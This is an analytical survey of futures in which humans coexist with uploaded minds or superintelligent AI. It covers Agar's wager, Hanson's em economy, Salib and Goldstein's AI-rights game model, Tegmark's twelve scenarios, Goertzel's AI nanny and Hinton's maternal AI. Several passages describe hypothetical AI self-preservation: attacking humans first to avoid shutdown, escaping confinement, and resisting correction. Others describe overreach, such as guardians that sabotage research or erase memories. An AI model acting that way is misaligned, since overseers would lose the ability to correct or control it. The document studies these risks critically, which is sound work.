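Somebody who had to decide would not be able to wait for philosophers to agree. The philosopher Nicholas Agar therefore treats uploading as a bet, on the model of Pascal's wager about belief in God. He calls it Searle's Wager. It has four outcomes:

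| | Uploads are conscious, and yours is you | Uploads have no conscious thought |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | You live, with modest enhancements | You live, with modest enhancements |
| Upload and destroy the brain | You live, with enormous enhancements | You are dead |

Agar argues that even someone who is 80% sure that computers can think should refuse to be uploaded. If computers can't think, uploading would kill them, and they would lose more by dying than people do now, because medicine will probably have learned to extend life greatly before anyone learns to upload a mind. He makes an exception for people who are already dying. He also argues that the gain is smaller than it looks. Most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of $1 million than a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although the average payout is the same, because the first million buys most of what they want.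 Similarly, modest enhancements would already give people long and healthy lives. Enormous ones might take away what they value now, since a parent who became a superintelligence might stop caring about their children.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this claim about value. Let death count as 0 and a long life with the brain intact as 1, and let *V* be the worth of an uploaded life by the person's present desires. At 80% confidence, uploading is the better bet if

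0.8 × *V* > 1,

that is, if the uploaded life is more than 25% better. Kurzweil's followers would think that an easy target, and Agar has to deny that uploading meets it. But his table leaves out an outcome, in which the upload is conscious and is somebody else. If a person is also only 80% sure of surviving as a conscious upload, the chance of success drops to 64%, and *V* must exceed about 1.56. Gradual uploading might reduce this second risk, but it would do nothing about the first if biological theorists are right.

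Levy (2011), in *Searle's wager*, objects that a rule against doing anything that might entail death can't guide action, because too many actions fall under it. He also thinks uploading is less likely to entail death than Agar recognises. The first objection works against Agar's bolder statements, such as his claim that uploading is irrational for anyone who is not certain that Kurzweil is right. It doesn't work against the version of his argument that uses probabilities, since Agar concedes that a tiny chance of death might not be enough to make uploading irrational. They still disagree about how large the risk is and how valuable the benefits would be, and nobody has a test that would settle the size of the risk.

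Agar himself gives a reason to doubt the top row of the table, in which those who refuse to upload will live. Later in the same paper, he argues that there is little chance of a stable social compact between uploaded beings, whose powers keep growing, and people who stay biological. If refusing also carried a one-in-five risk of death, the two risks would cancel out, and uploading would be the better choice whenever an uploaded life was any better at all. Agar wants his argument to influence which kinds of AI research people support now, and it is more convincing as advice to a society that has not yet developed uploading than to a person whose neighbours have already uploaded.

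## Hanson's economy of copied minds and coexistence under law

In *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), the economist Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, assumes that engineers learn to emulate brains cheaply, perhaps within a century, and applies standard economics to the result. The emulations, which he calls "ems", take almost all the jobs, and humans live comfortably on the margins as owners of part of the new economy. The scenario does not depend on whether an em is the same person as the human it came from, because employers only need it to do the work for less than a human would. The outcome fits Chalmers's category of inferiority, although humans keep their property rights.

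### Wages in a world of copies

Suppose, for illustration, that the hardware, power and cooling for one em accountant cost 50 cents an hour, and that accountants earn $50 an hour. Anyone who runs another copy keeps the difference, so copies multiply and pay falls until one more is barely worth running. Hanson estimates that almost all wages would end up within about a factor of four of the hardware cost once ems of about 1,000 different people were competing for jobs. In this example, that means at most about $2 an hour, which is too little to cover a human accountant's food and housing.

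Ems would have little money but need not suffer hunger, pain or sickness. They would work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day, mostly in virtual offices, and most would be temporary copies that end after one short task. Hanson reminds readers who find such wages frightening that nearly all animals, and nearly all humans until a few hundred years ago, lived at about this level. A reviewer for Econlib (2016) quotes the passage as an example of how Hanson's attempts to calm readers backfire.

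Human wages might rise before falling. Machines raise the value of jobs they can't do, just as mass-produced cars raised the pay of car designers, and lower the value of jobs they can do. In an earlier growth model, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson found that wages rise while computers do only a few jobs and can fall once they do most of them. Machines with the abilities of a human brain would become able to do a vast number of jobs at about the same time, so wages could start falling suddenly.

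Hanson expects an em economy to double every few weeks. Factories today need about that long to produce their own mass in goods, and in an em economy they could make workers as fast as machines, so growth would no longer wait for children to grow up. He also bases his forecast on past growth rates. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, he estimates that the number of human hunters doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 900 years and the industrial economy every 15. Each new era grew between 60 and 250 times as fast as the last, and he concludes that the next would double in "somewhere from a week to a month".

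His own figures give a slower rate, since fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 is about three weeks. Two transitions are also a very small sample, and the earlier one depends on guesses about prehistoric populations. Econlib's reviewer wrote that monthly doubling is an extraordinary claim for which Hanson lacks the extraordinary evidence. Hanson complained on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the magazine had made his opening too bold. In his last draft, he wrote only that the coming economy "may" follow another such break.

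### A smaller share of a larger total

Human prospects depend less on the exact growth rate than on who owns the growing assets. Hanson expects the human fraction of the world's wealth to fall while the total that humans own rises fast. As an invented example, suppose that humans own 90% of all wealth when the ems arrive, and that total wealth doubles every month. Suppose also that human wealth doubles only every two months, because people spend part of their returns and invest less shrewdly than minds that think a thousand times faster. After *m* months, the human share is 90% × 2^(−*m*/2).

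| Months | Total wealth | Human wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| 2 | 400 | 180 | 45% |
| 6 | 6,400 | 720 | 11% |
| 12 | 409,600 | 5,760 | 1.4% |
| 24 | about 1.7 billion | 368,640 | 0.02% |

After one year, humans are 64 times richer and own about a seventieth of the world. This is the main reason for optimism in the scenario. Hanson wrote in 2008 that any small part of so much wealth should let humans live comfortably "somewhere".

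Humans in the example are 64 times richer only in goods that the new economy can keep producing, and it can't produce much more land. If the price of land rises in step with total wealth, it goes up 4,096-fold in the year, and someone whose savings grew 64-fold can afford one sixty-fourth as much land as before. A homeowner could stay put and hardly notice, but a tenant with a good portfolio might have to move a long way. Hanson expects rents in em cities to exclude most humans, who would live far away. The Econlib reviewer thought "marginalized" a bizarre word for people in comfortable retirement on their investments, but it describes their lack of influence rather well.

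The average also doesn't apply to people who start with no property, because they have nothing to multiply by 64. Hanson advises anyone who wants to survive in an em world to diversify their assets away from wages. That is sound advice for people who have something to invest, but he also estimates that about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, and many people have no other income. They would depend on relatives, charity or a state that taxes the new wealth to support them, as in Moravec's pension scheme.

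The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares displaced human workers to horses in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Carriages and ploughs made horses more useful until cars and tractors replaced them. Horses had no savings, and once their labour was worth less than their feed, many owners sent them to slaughter. Bostrom notes that humans, unlike horses, own capital, and Hanson relies on this difference. *The Economic Singularity discussion paper and questions* gives another reason why mechanisation put horses out of work but spared people, which is that people could also sell mental work. Ems would remove that advantage. A person without property would then be in the horse's economic position, but would still have a vote and perhaps a family to turn to.

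### Law instead of shared values

The owners stay comfortable only as long as nobody takes their property. Hanson thinks people who worry about this should care less about whether the machines share human values and more about whether they obey the law. Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes his comparison with choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need the locals to be "law-abiding enough to respect our property rights", and can do without a shared religion or taste in music.

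Hanson expects ems to obey the law because they would need it for their own purposes. Ems own things, sign contracts and compete with one another, so they need courts that protect owners. If the same law covers humans, a government that seizes human savings shows every em that its own savings are at risk. Hanson also thinks that emulated minds become inflexible after a few subjective centuries and have to retire, so a working em that helped to rob slow, unproductive owners would be attacking a group it expected to join.

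But a law can protect one group of owners and exclude another. Slaveholding societies, for example, had careful property law for free people. The ems could easily write a rule that covers retired ems but leaves out anyone with a biological brain.

Chalmers objects that a far stronger party has little reason to keep laws made with a weaker one. Human courts work because the state is stronger than either side of a lawsuit, while in Hanson's world the police and judges would soon be ems too. Hanson's argument can hold even if humans are weak, because a single em that stole from a human would have to fear the other ems. That protection fails if the ems act together, and Hanson gives some reason to think they could. He expects most wages to go to about 1,000 "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person, whose members trust one another more than families do today. A few hundred clans could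 agree on a new property law far more easily than billions of individuals.

The law would also have to last for a long time as ems experience it. Hanson suggests that the em era might last only a year or two, but a typical em would run at a thousand times human speed and so experience one or two thousand years. Few human property systems have survived that long without a confiscation. He accepts that the stability of em civilisation limits how long any slow retiree, em or human, can live.

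In the 2008 article, Hanson gave a different argument for peace. Short people do not plot to murder tall people, because the two groups trade, make friends and marry, whereas wars break out between nations and ethnic groups that live largely apart. He concluded that robots well integrated into the human economy would be unlikely to exterminate humans. The humans of *The Age of Em* are poorly integrated by that standard, since they do no paid work, live far from the cities and think too slowly to converse with most of the inhabitants. Hanson recommends mixing em and human institutions, which would help, but the economics of his scenario separate the two populations.

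### Copies that were never human

Hanson's forecast is conditional. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he says the book describes the world, "at least for a while", if emulations are the first cheap form of human-level AI. He assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrived, so employers would want em labour for a substantial period. By 2026 this looks like the book's weakest assumption. Systems trained on data already write software and do research tasks, while nobody has emulated a human brain. Hanson had written that emulation needs fast computers, detailed scans and good models of every type of brain cell, and he guessed that the cell models would take longest. Only the computers have come close to what emulation needs, and AI companies use them for training.

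Much of the economics carries over anyway. A company can train a model once and run as many copies as it has hardware for, as Hanson's investors do with an em. His forecast of fast growth depends on machines that do most important mental tasks as well as people, whether or not they are emulations. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies the argument about wages to AI in general. The world's supply of computing power doubles every few years, but doubling the American railway network would be an enormous job. If digital workers multiply much faster than the railways, factories and other things they work with, each extra worker adds less output, and wages fall for everyone who does the same kind of work.

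In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) also support the hopeful half of the scenario. They expect full automation to push wages down, possibly below what a person needs to live on, but still make most people much better off, because people also have income from investments and other sources. Their company has an interest in automating work, and their conclusion faces the same questions about land, people without assets and the safety of property.

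Hanson's case for safety applies less well to trained models than to ems. An em accountant remembers a human childhood and has a human's habit of respecting contracts, and Hanson expects ems to feel gratitude towards humans, if not respect. A trained model has learned from human writing, but it has whatever goals its training produced. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Hanson discussed how human brains resemble language models and old software systems, and what AI would have to do before it had a large effect on the economy. In 2023 he argued that AI systems of any kind are humanity's descendants, and that most fear of them is fear of a changed future. This argument from kinship has the same weakness as Moravec's and Sutton's versions, and it does not make a pensioner any more secure.

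### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

If the machines feel no kinship or gratitude, they need some other reason to leave humans alone. To provide one, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) that capable AI systems should have the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which companies already have.

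Under present law, an AI system is its maker's property. If the system's goals differ from the company's, the company may switch it off or retrain it, and the police and courts will support the company. A system able to foresee this has a reason to disable humans first, and humans who foresee that have a reason to act even sooner. Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game with payoffs in arbitrary units.

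| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Attacking, which for humans includes shutting the system down, gives each side a higher payoff whatever the other does: 1,000 instead of 0 if the other attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it stays peaceful. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although both would get 3,000 if neither attacked, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

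Threatening to punish the AI changes nothing, because it already expects shutdown. Promising not to harm it works only for some payoffs. The AI must get more than the 1,000 it could win by fighting, and humans must keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. Both conditions can be met if a one-sided attack yields 5,000, but not if it yields 3,999, in which case the dilemma remains. Humans would also give up something every day they kept the promise, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will keep it. A contract not to attack wouldn't help either, because the winner of the war would leave no court in which to sue.

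Courts can, however, enforce small contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time to use as it likes. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each exchange gives each side 3 units and that they can repeat it indefinitely. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has 5,001 units, more than it could have won by attacking at the start. Peace is then the best outcome for both, though not the only stable one. If either side expects an attack, it still does better by attacking first, so granting AIs legal rights also helps show that humans intend to trade.

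The result is more delicate than the totals suggest. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than present ones, and say that including it would in general just require more exchanges. But if each exchange is worth only a fraction *d* of the one before, the value of trading forever is

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*),

which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. A chance of just 0.1% per exchange that trade will end brings the total down to 3,000, and an attack on a peaceful partner then pays better. They also give an attacker 5,000 in total however long it has traded beforehand. In practice, every vaccine and data centre that trade produced would add to what the attacker could seize.

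Salib and Goldstein support the model with evidence from human conflicts, such as an encouraging finding that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. But both groups in those cities continued to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme needs human labour to remain valuable to machines, since trade in resources alone ends once the machines have bought what they want.

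They think human labour could stay valuable even if machines were better at every task. They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers and is short of computer chips. It could maintain its own servers better than people can, but steering the repair robots would use computing time it could spend finding primes. So it gives humans something in exchange for doing the repairs, perhaps a vaccine formula. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it does not disappear as the AI gets more capable. But whether the AI gains from trading depends on what is scarce. If it is short of energy, which humans also need to stay alive, it does better to take the energy and do the repairs itself.

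Hanson's humans would therefore get little help from the proposal. They own property but no longer work, and once the machines could run the economy alone, the humans could offer them only permission to use property that the machines could take by force. The humans would have to rely on the losses a seizure would cause to deter the machines. In Salib and Goldstein's example, war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can then expect 40% from fighting, so both do better under any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%. If the machines' chance of winning were 99%, they could expect 79.2% from war, and a peaceful division would have to give them at least that much.

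On these figures, the shrinking human share would give machines less reason to start such a war. Machines that already owned 98.6% of the world, as they do after a year in the earlier example, would lose far more than they could gain. Quiet expropriation would be less destructive, though, and people have often tolerated the damage it does. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the fortunes of Jewish merchants. Foreign traders became reluctant to do business in Portugal because they could not recover their loans when a debtor went to prison, but the seizures went on.

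Salib and Goldstein also concede Chalmers's point in the extreme case. An AI that could win without losses and had no use for human help would have no reason to trade. They argue that such an AI would have to be very powerful, and that their proposal covers the wide range of systems below that level. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a forum post that takes up their model, calls the model a notable exception in a field with almost no formal analysis of strategy between humans and AI.

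To keep AI systems within that range, Salib and Goldstein would deny them some rights that humans have. An AI could own property and sign contracts, but it would have no right to improve itself, keep its affairs private or copy itself freely, since unlimited copies could soon outnumber people and coordinate against them. Hanson's economy depends on cheap copying. In 2008 he predicted that restrictions on cheap robots would create a sprawling black market unless governments enforced them harshly worldwide.

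## Tegmark's twelve scenarios, from human mastery to the zoo

Hanson forecasts that humans and machines will live under one property law. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark treats this as one of twelve possible outcomes. Because people will build the machines themselves, Tegmark thinks it is a mistake to ask what will happen, and he instead asks readers which outcome they want. The Future of Life Institute put the same question to the public in its *Superintelligence survey*.

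| Scenario | Superintelligence? | Humans survive? | In control | What humans do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Yes | Yes | Property owners, mostly machines | Live on income from land, merge with machines or keep to human-only zones |
| Benevolent dictator | Yes | Yes | One machine, openly | Enjoy leisure under strict rules |
| Egalitarian utopia | No | Yes | Humans | Create and invent on a guaranteed income while robots work |
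| Gatekeeper | Yes | Yes | Humans, except over AI research | Run their own affairs with limited technology |
| Protector god | Yes | Yes | One machine, in secret | Run their lives with help they don't notice |
| Enslaved god | Yes | Yes | The humans who confine the machine | Use its inventions, for good or ill |
| Conquerors | Yes | No | Machines | Nothing, because the machines have got rid of them |
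| Descendants | Yes | No | Machines | Take pride in their heirs and die out |
| Zookeeper | Yes | Some | One machine | Live like zoo animals |
| 1984 | No | Yes | A human surveillance state | Live under a ban on some AI research |
| Reversion | No | Yes | Humans | Live without modern technology, like the Amish |
| Self-destruction | No | No | Nobody | Nothing, because they have killed themselves |

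Chalmers's four places depend mainly on how people's abilities compare with the machines'. By that measure, unenhanced humans are inferior in every scenario where they share a world with a superintelligence. Tegmark pays more attention to who is in control. People could be equally outclassed whether they controlled the machine, lived under its care or were kept in its zoo, but their lives would be very different in each case.

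### Neighbours with property rights

Tegmark's "libertarian utopia" has three kinds of territory. Competing superintelligences own most of the machine zones, which contain factories and computers but no biological life. Humans, robots and hybrids share the mixed zones. In the human-only zones, residents ban machines of human-level intelligence and forbid anyone to sell property to non-humans. Land is the only thing humans own that the machines want to buy, so most landowners in the mixed zones sell a little of it in return for a permanent income for themselves and their descendants.

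Land gives humans something to trade after their labour has lost its value, but they can sell each plot only once. A family that has sold its land then depends on payments that no human court could enforce.

Tegmark doubts that the arrangement would last. He sees no reason to expect the balance of power between several superintelligences to hold for millennia, since they might merge or the smartest might take over. The superintelligences would also not need humans, because they could do all human work better and more cheaply. Kurzweil expects machines to respect the species that created them. Tegmark replies that humans feel gratitude but show little towards DNA, which created them, and use birth control to thwart its goals.

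Machines could end up with the land without ever breaking the law, through voluntary sales that leave each seller better off. They could persuade people to sell it for a life of luxury, and persuade voters in the human-only zones to lift the ban on sales. Tegmark notes that even a firm opponent of technology might sell some land to save a sick child. If humans sold 1% of their remaining land every year, they would have 37% of it left after a century and less than 1% after five centuries.

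The human population might also shrink without any interference. Tegmark thinks that low birth rates, like those already seen in Japan and Germany, could drive humans extinct in a few millennia. The arithmetic supports his estimate. If women had 1.4 children on average, rather than the roughly 2.1 needed to replace the population, each generation would be two-thirds the size of the last. Eight billion people would fall to one in about 56 generations, or 1,700 years. This assumes that every group keeps its birth rate low. Groups that prefer large families would make up a growing share of the population, so the total would probably recover if they still had somewhere to live.

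The libertarian utopia would permit much cruelty while it lasted, because its only rule protects property. People who own nothing might live in squalor or servitude. Tegmark adds that a vindictive person could legally torture an uploaded copy of an enemy, more intensely and for longer than any biological body could endure.

### Machines under human control

Tegmark uses the name "enslaved god" for a superintelligence that humans confine and put to work. He thinks some AI researchers aim for this outcome by default. Tom Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in a 2015 interview that the relationship between humans and machines was obvious: "Machines are our slaves."

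Chalmers examined the strictest form of confinement, which he calls a "leakproof singularity", where the intelligence explosion takes place in a simulated world and nothing gets out. He concludes that this is impossible, or at least pointless, because a machine with no effect on the outside world is no use to anyone there. Its owners must at least observe it, and what they observe will influence what they do next. A useful machine therefore always has some influence over the people who decide whether to release it, and many of the benefits they hope for depend on releasing it. Chalmers thinks that a superintelligence that wanted to get out almost certainly would.

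Confining a machine would also mean keeping information about humans from it, since a superintelligence that understood human psychology could predict how its keepers would react. Today's leading systems already fail this condition because they learn from vast amounts of human writing. A machine that knew nothing about people could also hardly advise them on medicine or government.

Chalmers still recommends simulated worlds for early systems not far above human level. People could study such a system, slow it down if they disliked what they saw, and give it more access in stages if they approved. This is a reasonable way to inspect a machine before trusting it, but Tegmark's scenario requires people to keep a superintelligence confined for as long as they want to use it.

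Tegmark also argues that careful owners of a controlled superintelligence would use only inventions they could understand and build themselves, so they would have poorer technology than people living with a free one. Competition would make this caution hard to maintain. If rivals each controlled a superintelligence, the weaker side would be tempted to relax its controls to catch up, and whichever side believed its own was stronger might strike first.

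The scenario also gives mastery only to the people who control the machine. Tegmark says they could create a world free of disease and poverty, or one in which other people serve them as gladiators and sex slaves. Even if the founders are decent, their successors' goals may change over a few generations. He argues that a single leader is efficient but may become corrupt, and that replacing that leader is risky. A leadership open to outside ideas might let the machine change the leaders' values, while a closed one would fail to learn. The group would also have to outlast nearly all other organisations, most of which fall apart within years or decades.

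If the machine is conscious, there is also a moral objection. Tegmark raises it about using intelligent robots to do the work in his egalitarian utopia. He writes that white people in the American South ended up better off because slaves did much of their work, and that most people today would object to calling that progress. Chalmers says switching off a simulated world with conscious inhabitants would be a form of genocide, although he would allow its owners to slow it down or leave it isolated.

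Moravec's answer was to build robots that enjoy their position. That might excuse employing such a machine but not locking it up, since a machine content to serve would not need confining. If people had to confine it, it would presumably have some aim that confinement frustrated. The owners could say that they didn't yet know whether their machine was content. That justifies a period of caution, but it is a poor excuse for keeping a conscious being captive for centuries.

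### Dictators, gatekeepers and hidden gods

If humans can't control a superintelligence for long, they might try to build one that looks after them. Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" works out what makes people flourish and arranges the Earth accordingly, with sectors for learning, art, parties, wildlife, various religions and so on. Everybody wears a device that can track, punish, sedate or kill them. A few rules apply everywhere, including bans on harming others, making weapons and building a rival superintelligence. Each sector adds its own rules, which the machine also enforces. For example, two women who fall in love in a sector that punishes homosexuality must choose between prison and permanent exile. People live in great comfort, but many find their lives meaningless.

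The "gatekeeper" aims only to prevent a second superintelligence while interfering as little as possible. It might begin by promoting the view that humans should run their own affairs. If some researchers persisted, it could discourage them, then distract them, and finally sabotage their work, perhaps by erasing their memories of it. Humans would decide everything else, including whether to go to war, and the gatekeeper would not stop them from causing great suffering or even dying out.

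The "protector god" cares about human happiness but hides, because people are happier if they feel in control. It intervenes in ways that look like luck. Tegmark suggests it might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke in the 1930s. It can also plant ideas for inventions in people's sleep, so a chemist might wake up with the formula for a cure and take pride in the machine's discovery. It has to let some preventable suffering happen so that nobody becomes suspicious. Humans mostly make their own decisions, but their feeling of control is partly false.

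The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a guardian that would eventually step down. He argues that nobody can halt technology, that it lets small groups do more and more damage with less money and skill, and that governments are too slow to keep watch. He also thinks that nobody knows how to build a vastly superhuman machine that reliably respects human values. A weaker machine might keep the world safe while people worked on that problem. It would be perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. Its built-in goals would include:

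- a strong inhibition against changing its own goals or rapidly changing its intelligence;
- a mandate to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- a mandate to help end disease, involuntary death and shortages of ordinary goods;
- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals;
- a strong inhibition against actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance;
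- openness to thoughtful people who suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals.

Goertzel admits that the idea is "odious", but says the same of government, which he also considers necessary. He calls the 200-year figure somewhat arbitrary. A journal version of the proposal, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny that would prevent an intelligence explosion forever. Such a nanny would be a permanent example of what Chalmers calls a defeater.

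The proposal makes sense only if a nanny is much easier to build than a trustworthy superintelligence. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon dispute this, arguing that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems. Goertzel replies that the nanny would avoid the hardest problem, which is keeping a machine's goals intact while it repeatedly redesigns itself. That is a real advantage, but the designers would still have to define, for instance, an "involuntary" death or what people would oppose if they knew about it. A mistake in either definition would matter a great deal because the machine would have the whole world under surveillance.

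In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, suggested that humans try to build machines that feel about people as mothers feel about their babies, instead of relying on rules. He told a conference in Las Vegas that trying to keep AI systems submissive is "not going to work" because they will be much smarter than people and will find ways around any controls, CNN's Egan reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*. According to Futurism's *Mommy Issues*, he expects any smart AI agent to develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. He knows of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother.

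Hinton told Zhao (2025) that evolution did a great deal to build maternal instincts, so that a mother cannot tolerate the sound of her baby crying. These instincts explain why the model works in nature. They spread over a very long time because mothers whose babies survived passed on their genes. AI developers would have to reproduce them without a comparable process, and TMTPost's *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity* reports that Hinton admitted the technical details were unclear.

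A baby's control over its mother is also very limited. Crying brings food and comfort, but the baby has no say in where the family lives or how its mother spends her day. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected at the same conference that people should never have to give up their dignity, and called for AI that preserves "human dignity and agency". Hinton might answer that people don't have that choice, since he believes a machine that doesn't parent him will replace him. If he is right, people would lose the dignity and agency Li wants to preserve, and her objection doesn't explain how they could keep them.

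Moravec called the machines humanity's children, whereas Hinton compares humans to babies and the superintelligence to their mother. Human babies grow up, and good parents help them become independent, but unenhanced adults would never catch up with a superintelligent mother. They would need her forever unless she helped them become her equals, as Chalmers would prefer.

### Whether people could correct a guardian

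A guardian's designers will probably make some mistake in its goals, if only because they can't foresee every situation. People would then need to notice the mistake and be able to fix it. Goertzel considers the case in which someone discovers a fatal flaw shortly after the nanny takes over, when nobody can undo the decision, and his only response is "Oops."

He says more about the danger that the nanny might misinterpret its goals. It is supposed to listen when intelligent, thoughtful people tell it that it has done so, but he concedes that it might misinterpret this instruction too. The nanny would also decide who counted as thoughtful. The instruction also conflicts with the nanny's goal of preventing technologies that threaten its ability to carry out its goals. Read literally, that goal would require it to prevent both an off switch and a program for rewriting its goals.

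The 200-year limit would at least end a bad nanny's rule, provided that the nanny kept the goal of stepping down and interpreted it correctly. But it would have to hand over to a more intelligent AI, and people might not have a safe one ready. Goertzel suggests that if they still didn't know how to build one after 200 years, they could start the nanny again for a couple of hundred more.

Tegmark's guardians would be even harder to correct. People who wanted more freedom under the benevolent dictator would keep quiet because they would know challenging it was suicidal. The gatekeeper would stop anyone who tried to build a better gatekeeper. People living under the protector god would not know there was anything to correct, and would probably blame its mistakes on bad luck.

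Hinton argues that most machines with a maternal instinct would not want to get rid of it, because they would not want people to die. Goertzel likewise expects the nanny to have no reason to change its goals. But a machine would protect a slightly mistaken goal in the same way. If it took caring for people to mean keeping them out of all danger, it might treat a request for more freedom as a parent treats a toddler who wants to play in the road. According to TechCentral.ie, whose columnist calls the metaphor sexist, Hinton thinks a mother is a better model than an assistant, because people can dismiss an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". Hinton sees this permanence as an advantage, but it would also leave people without a remedy if the machine cared for them badly.

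The guardian could instead revise its own morals. Nick Bostrom thinks its ethics should improve on present standards, just as present standards improve on those of people who kept slaves. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, considers this too dangerous. He would feel safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that "decides to consider the question for itself". Both approaches carry serious risks. A guardian with the fixed morals of 1700 would still enforce slavery, while one that revised its morals might reach conclusions that horrified everyone it looked after.

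A guardian that began well could also go wrong later. A message takes about 0.1 seconds to cross the Earth and come back, and Tegmark calculates that this delay would feel like four months to a small, fast AI. A planetary guardian would therefore have to let its local parts act without asking permission while making sure that none of them developed goals of its own, which is a smaller version of the problem its makers had faced with it.

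Goertzel's best suggestion is to learn how a nanny AI behaves before giving it much power. Such trials would catch some mistakes while people could still fix them. They would reveal less about how it would behave once it no longer needed human approval, because nobody could observe that until it had control.

### Reserves, pets and zoos

In Tegmark's "zookeeper" scenario, an AI keeps some humans alive, but they feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. Foro CILAC's *The 12 scenarios in which we could live* compares them to endangered pandas in zoos. Jerry Kaplan, who wrote *Humans Need Not Apply*, imagines machines farming humans or keeping them on a reserve, as humans do with chimpanzees. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak was more optimistic, saying in 2015 that a robot takeover would be good for the human race because people would become the robots' pampered pets.

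The comparisons imply different reasons for keeping humans, which affect how many would survive and how they would live. A zoo needs enough animals to display and breed. A zookeeper that kept 10,000 people would be keeping one in every 800,000 alive today. A reserve protects a species in its habitat and could hold far more people, but its wardens might not help someone who was ill or hungry. A pet owner usually cares about one particular animal, names it and pays for its treatment. But owners also decide whether their pets may breed, and have bred some dogs into shapes that make breathing hard.

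A machine would need some reason to keep humans. Moravec and Kurzweil both stress that doing so would take few resources, but that is not a reason to do it. Tegmark's "conquerors" get rid of humans because they see them as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. Even if the resources were trivial, humans who had built one superintelligence might build another, so leaving them alone would carry some risk.

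A machine's most dependable reason to keep humans would be that its makers had made it care about people. Otherwise, it might find humans scientifically interesting, but it could satisfy its curiosity with records, a small sample or a simulation. If it valued conscious life in general, it might prefer to fill the available space with minds that were happier or needed fewer resources. A machine with only a weak reason to keep humans, and some reason to fear them, would probably keep a few under close control, roughly as Tegmark's zookeeper does.

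A machine with a reason to keep humans alive would need a further reason to keep them well. If it wanted to preserve the species, it would succeed as long as people kept reproducing, however miserable they were. If it wanted to study natural human behaviour, it might refuse to cure diseases because that would spoil its observations. Zoos try to keep their animals healthy, but they also arrange the animals' lives to suit visitors. People, unlike pandas, might be able to tell a zookeeper what was wrong with their lives, but this would help only if the zookeeper cared.

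Tegmark also describes the benevolent dictator's Earth as a "highly enriched zoo environment" that is fun to live in. Its inhabitants are as powerless to leave or overrule their keeper as the zookeeper's captives are. They are better off because the dictator's goal is their flourishing, whereas the zookeeper has some other use for them. Innovation Vista's summary of the book counts both machines as friendly AI, which stretches the word, since any keeper that didn't kill everyone would then be friendly. Wozniak's pets could end up in either position, depending on whether their owners cared more about the pets' happiness or their own pleasure in having them.

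### From one outcome to another

Tegmark says that his list is not exhaustive, and that he chose it to span the range of possibilities. It does cover all four combinations of whether superintelligence comes to exist and whether humans survive. Six scenarios have both superintelligence and surviving humans, three have only humans, two have only superintelligence, and one, self-destruction, has neither.

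Tegmark's six scenarios in which humans and superintelligence both exist don't cover every possibility. A machine might keep billions of people alive in misery, which would be worse than the zoo. Everyone might become superintelligent, as Kurzweil hopes, whereas Tegmark includes humans merged with machines only as one group among others. Different regions could also have different arrangements. Globaia's *How It Could Go* maps 26 ways in which humans and AI might coexist, along with eight routes to a machine takeover, and finds that people surrender control in most of the 26. That count isn't evidence of what is likely, because it depends on which futures the map includes and how finely it divides them.

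The speed of the explosion would influence which scenario humans started in. Tegmark argues that if a machine went from below human level to far above it in days, it or its owners could take over before anyone caught up. That favours the scenarios with a single dictator, god or zookeeper. If the change took decades, competitors would have time to copy each breakthrough, and many powerful machines would probably exist at once, as in the libertarian utopia.

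Many of the scenarios could turn into others. An enslaved god might escape and become a conqueror or a dictator, depending on its goals. Its owners might also destroy themselves with its inventions. Several superintelligences under property law might become one. A dictator could turn into a protector god by hiding and erasing people's memories of it. The bans in "1984" and "Reversion" last only as long as every later generation upholds them.

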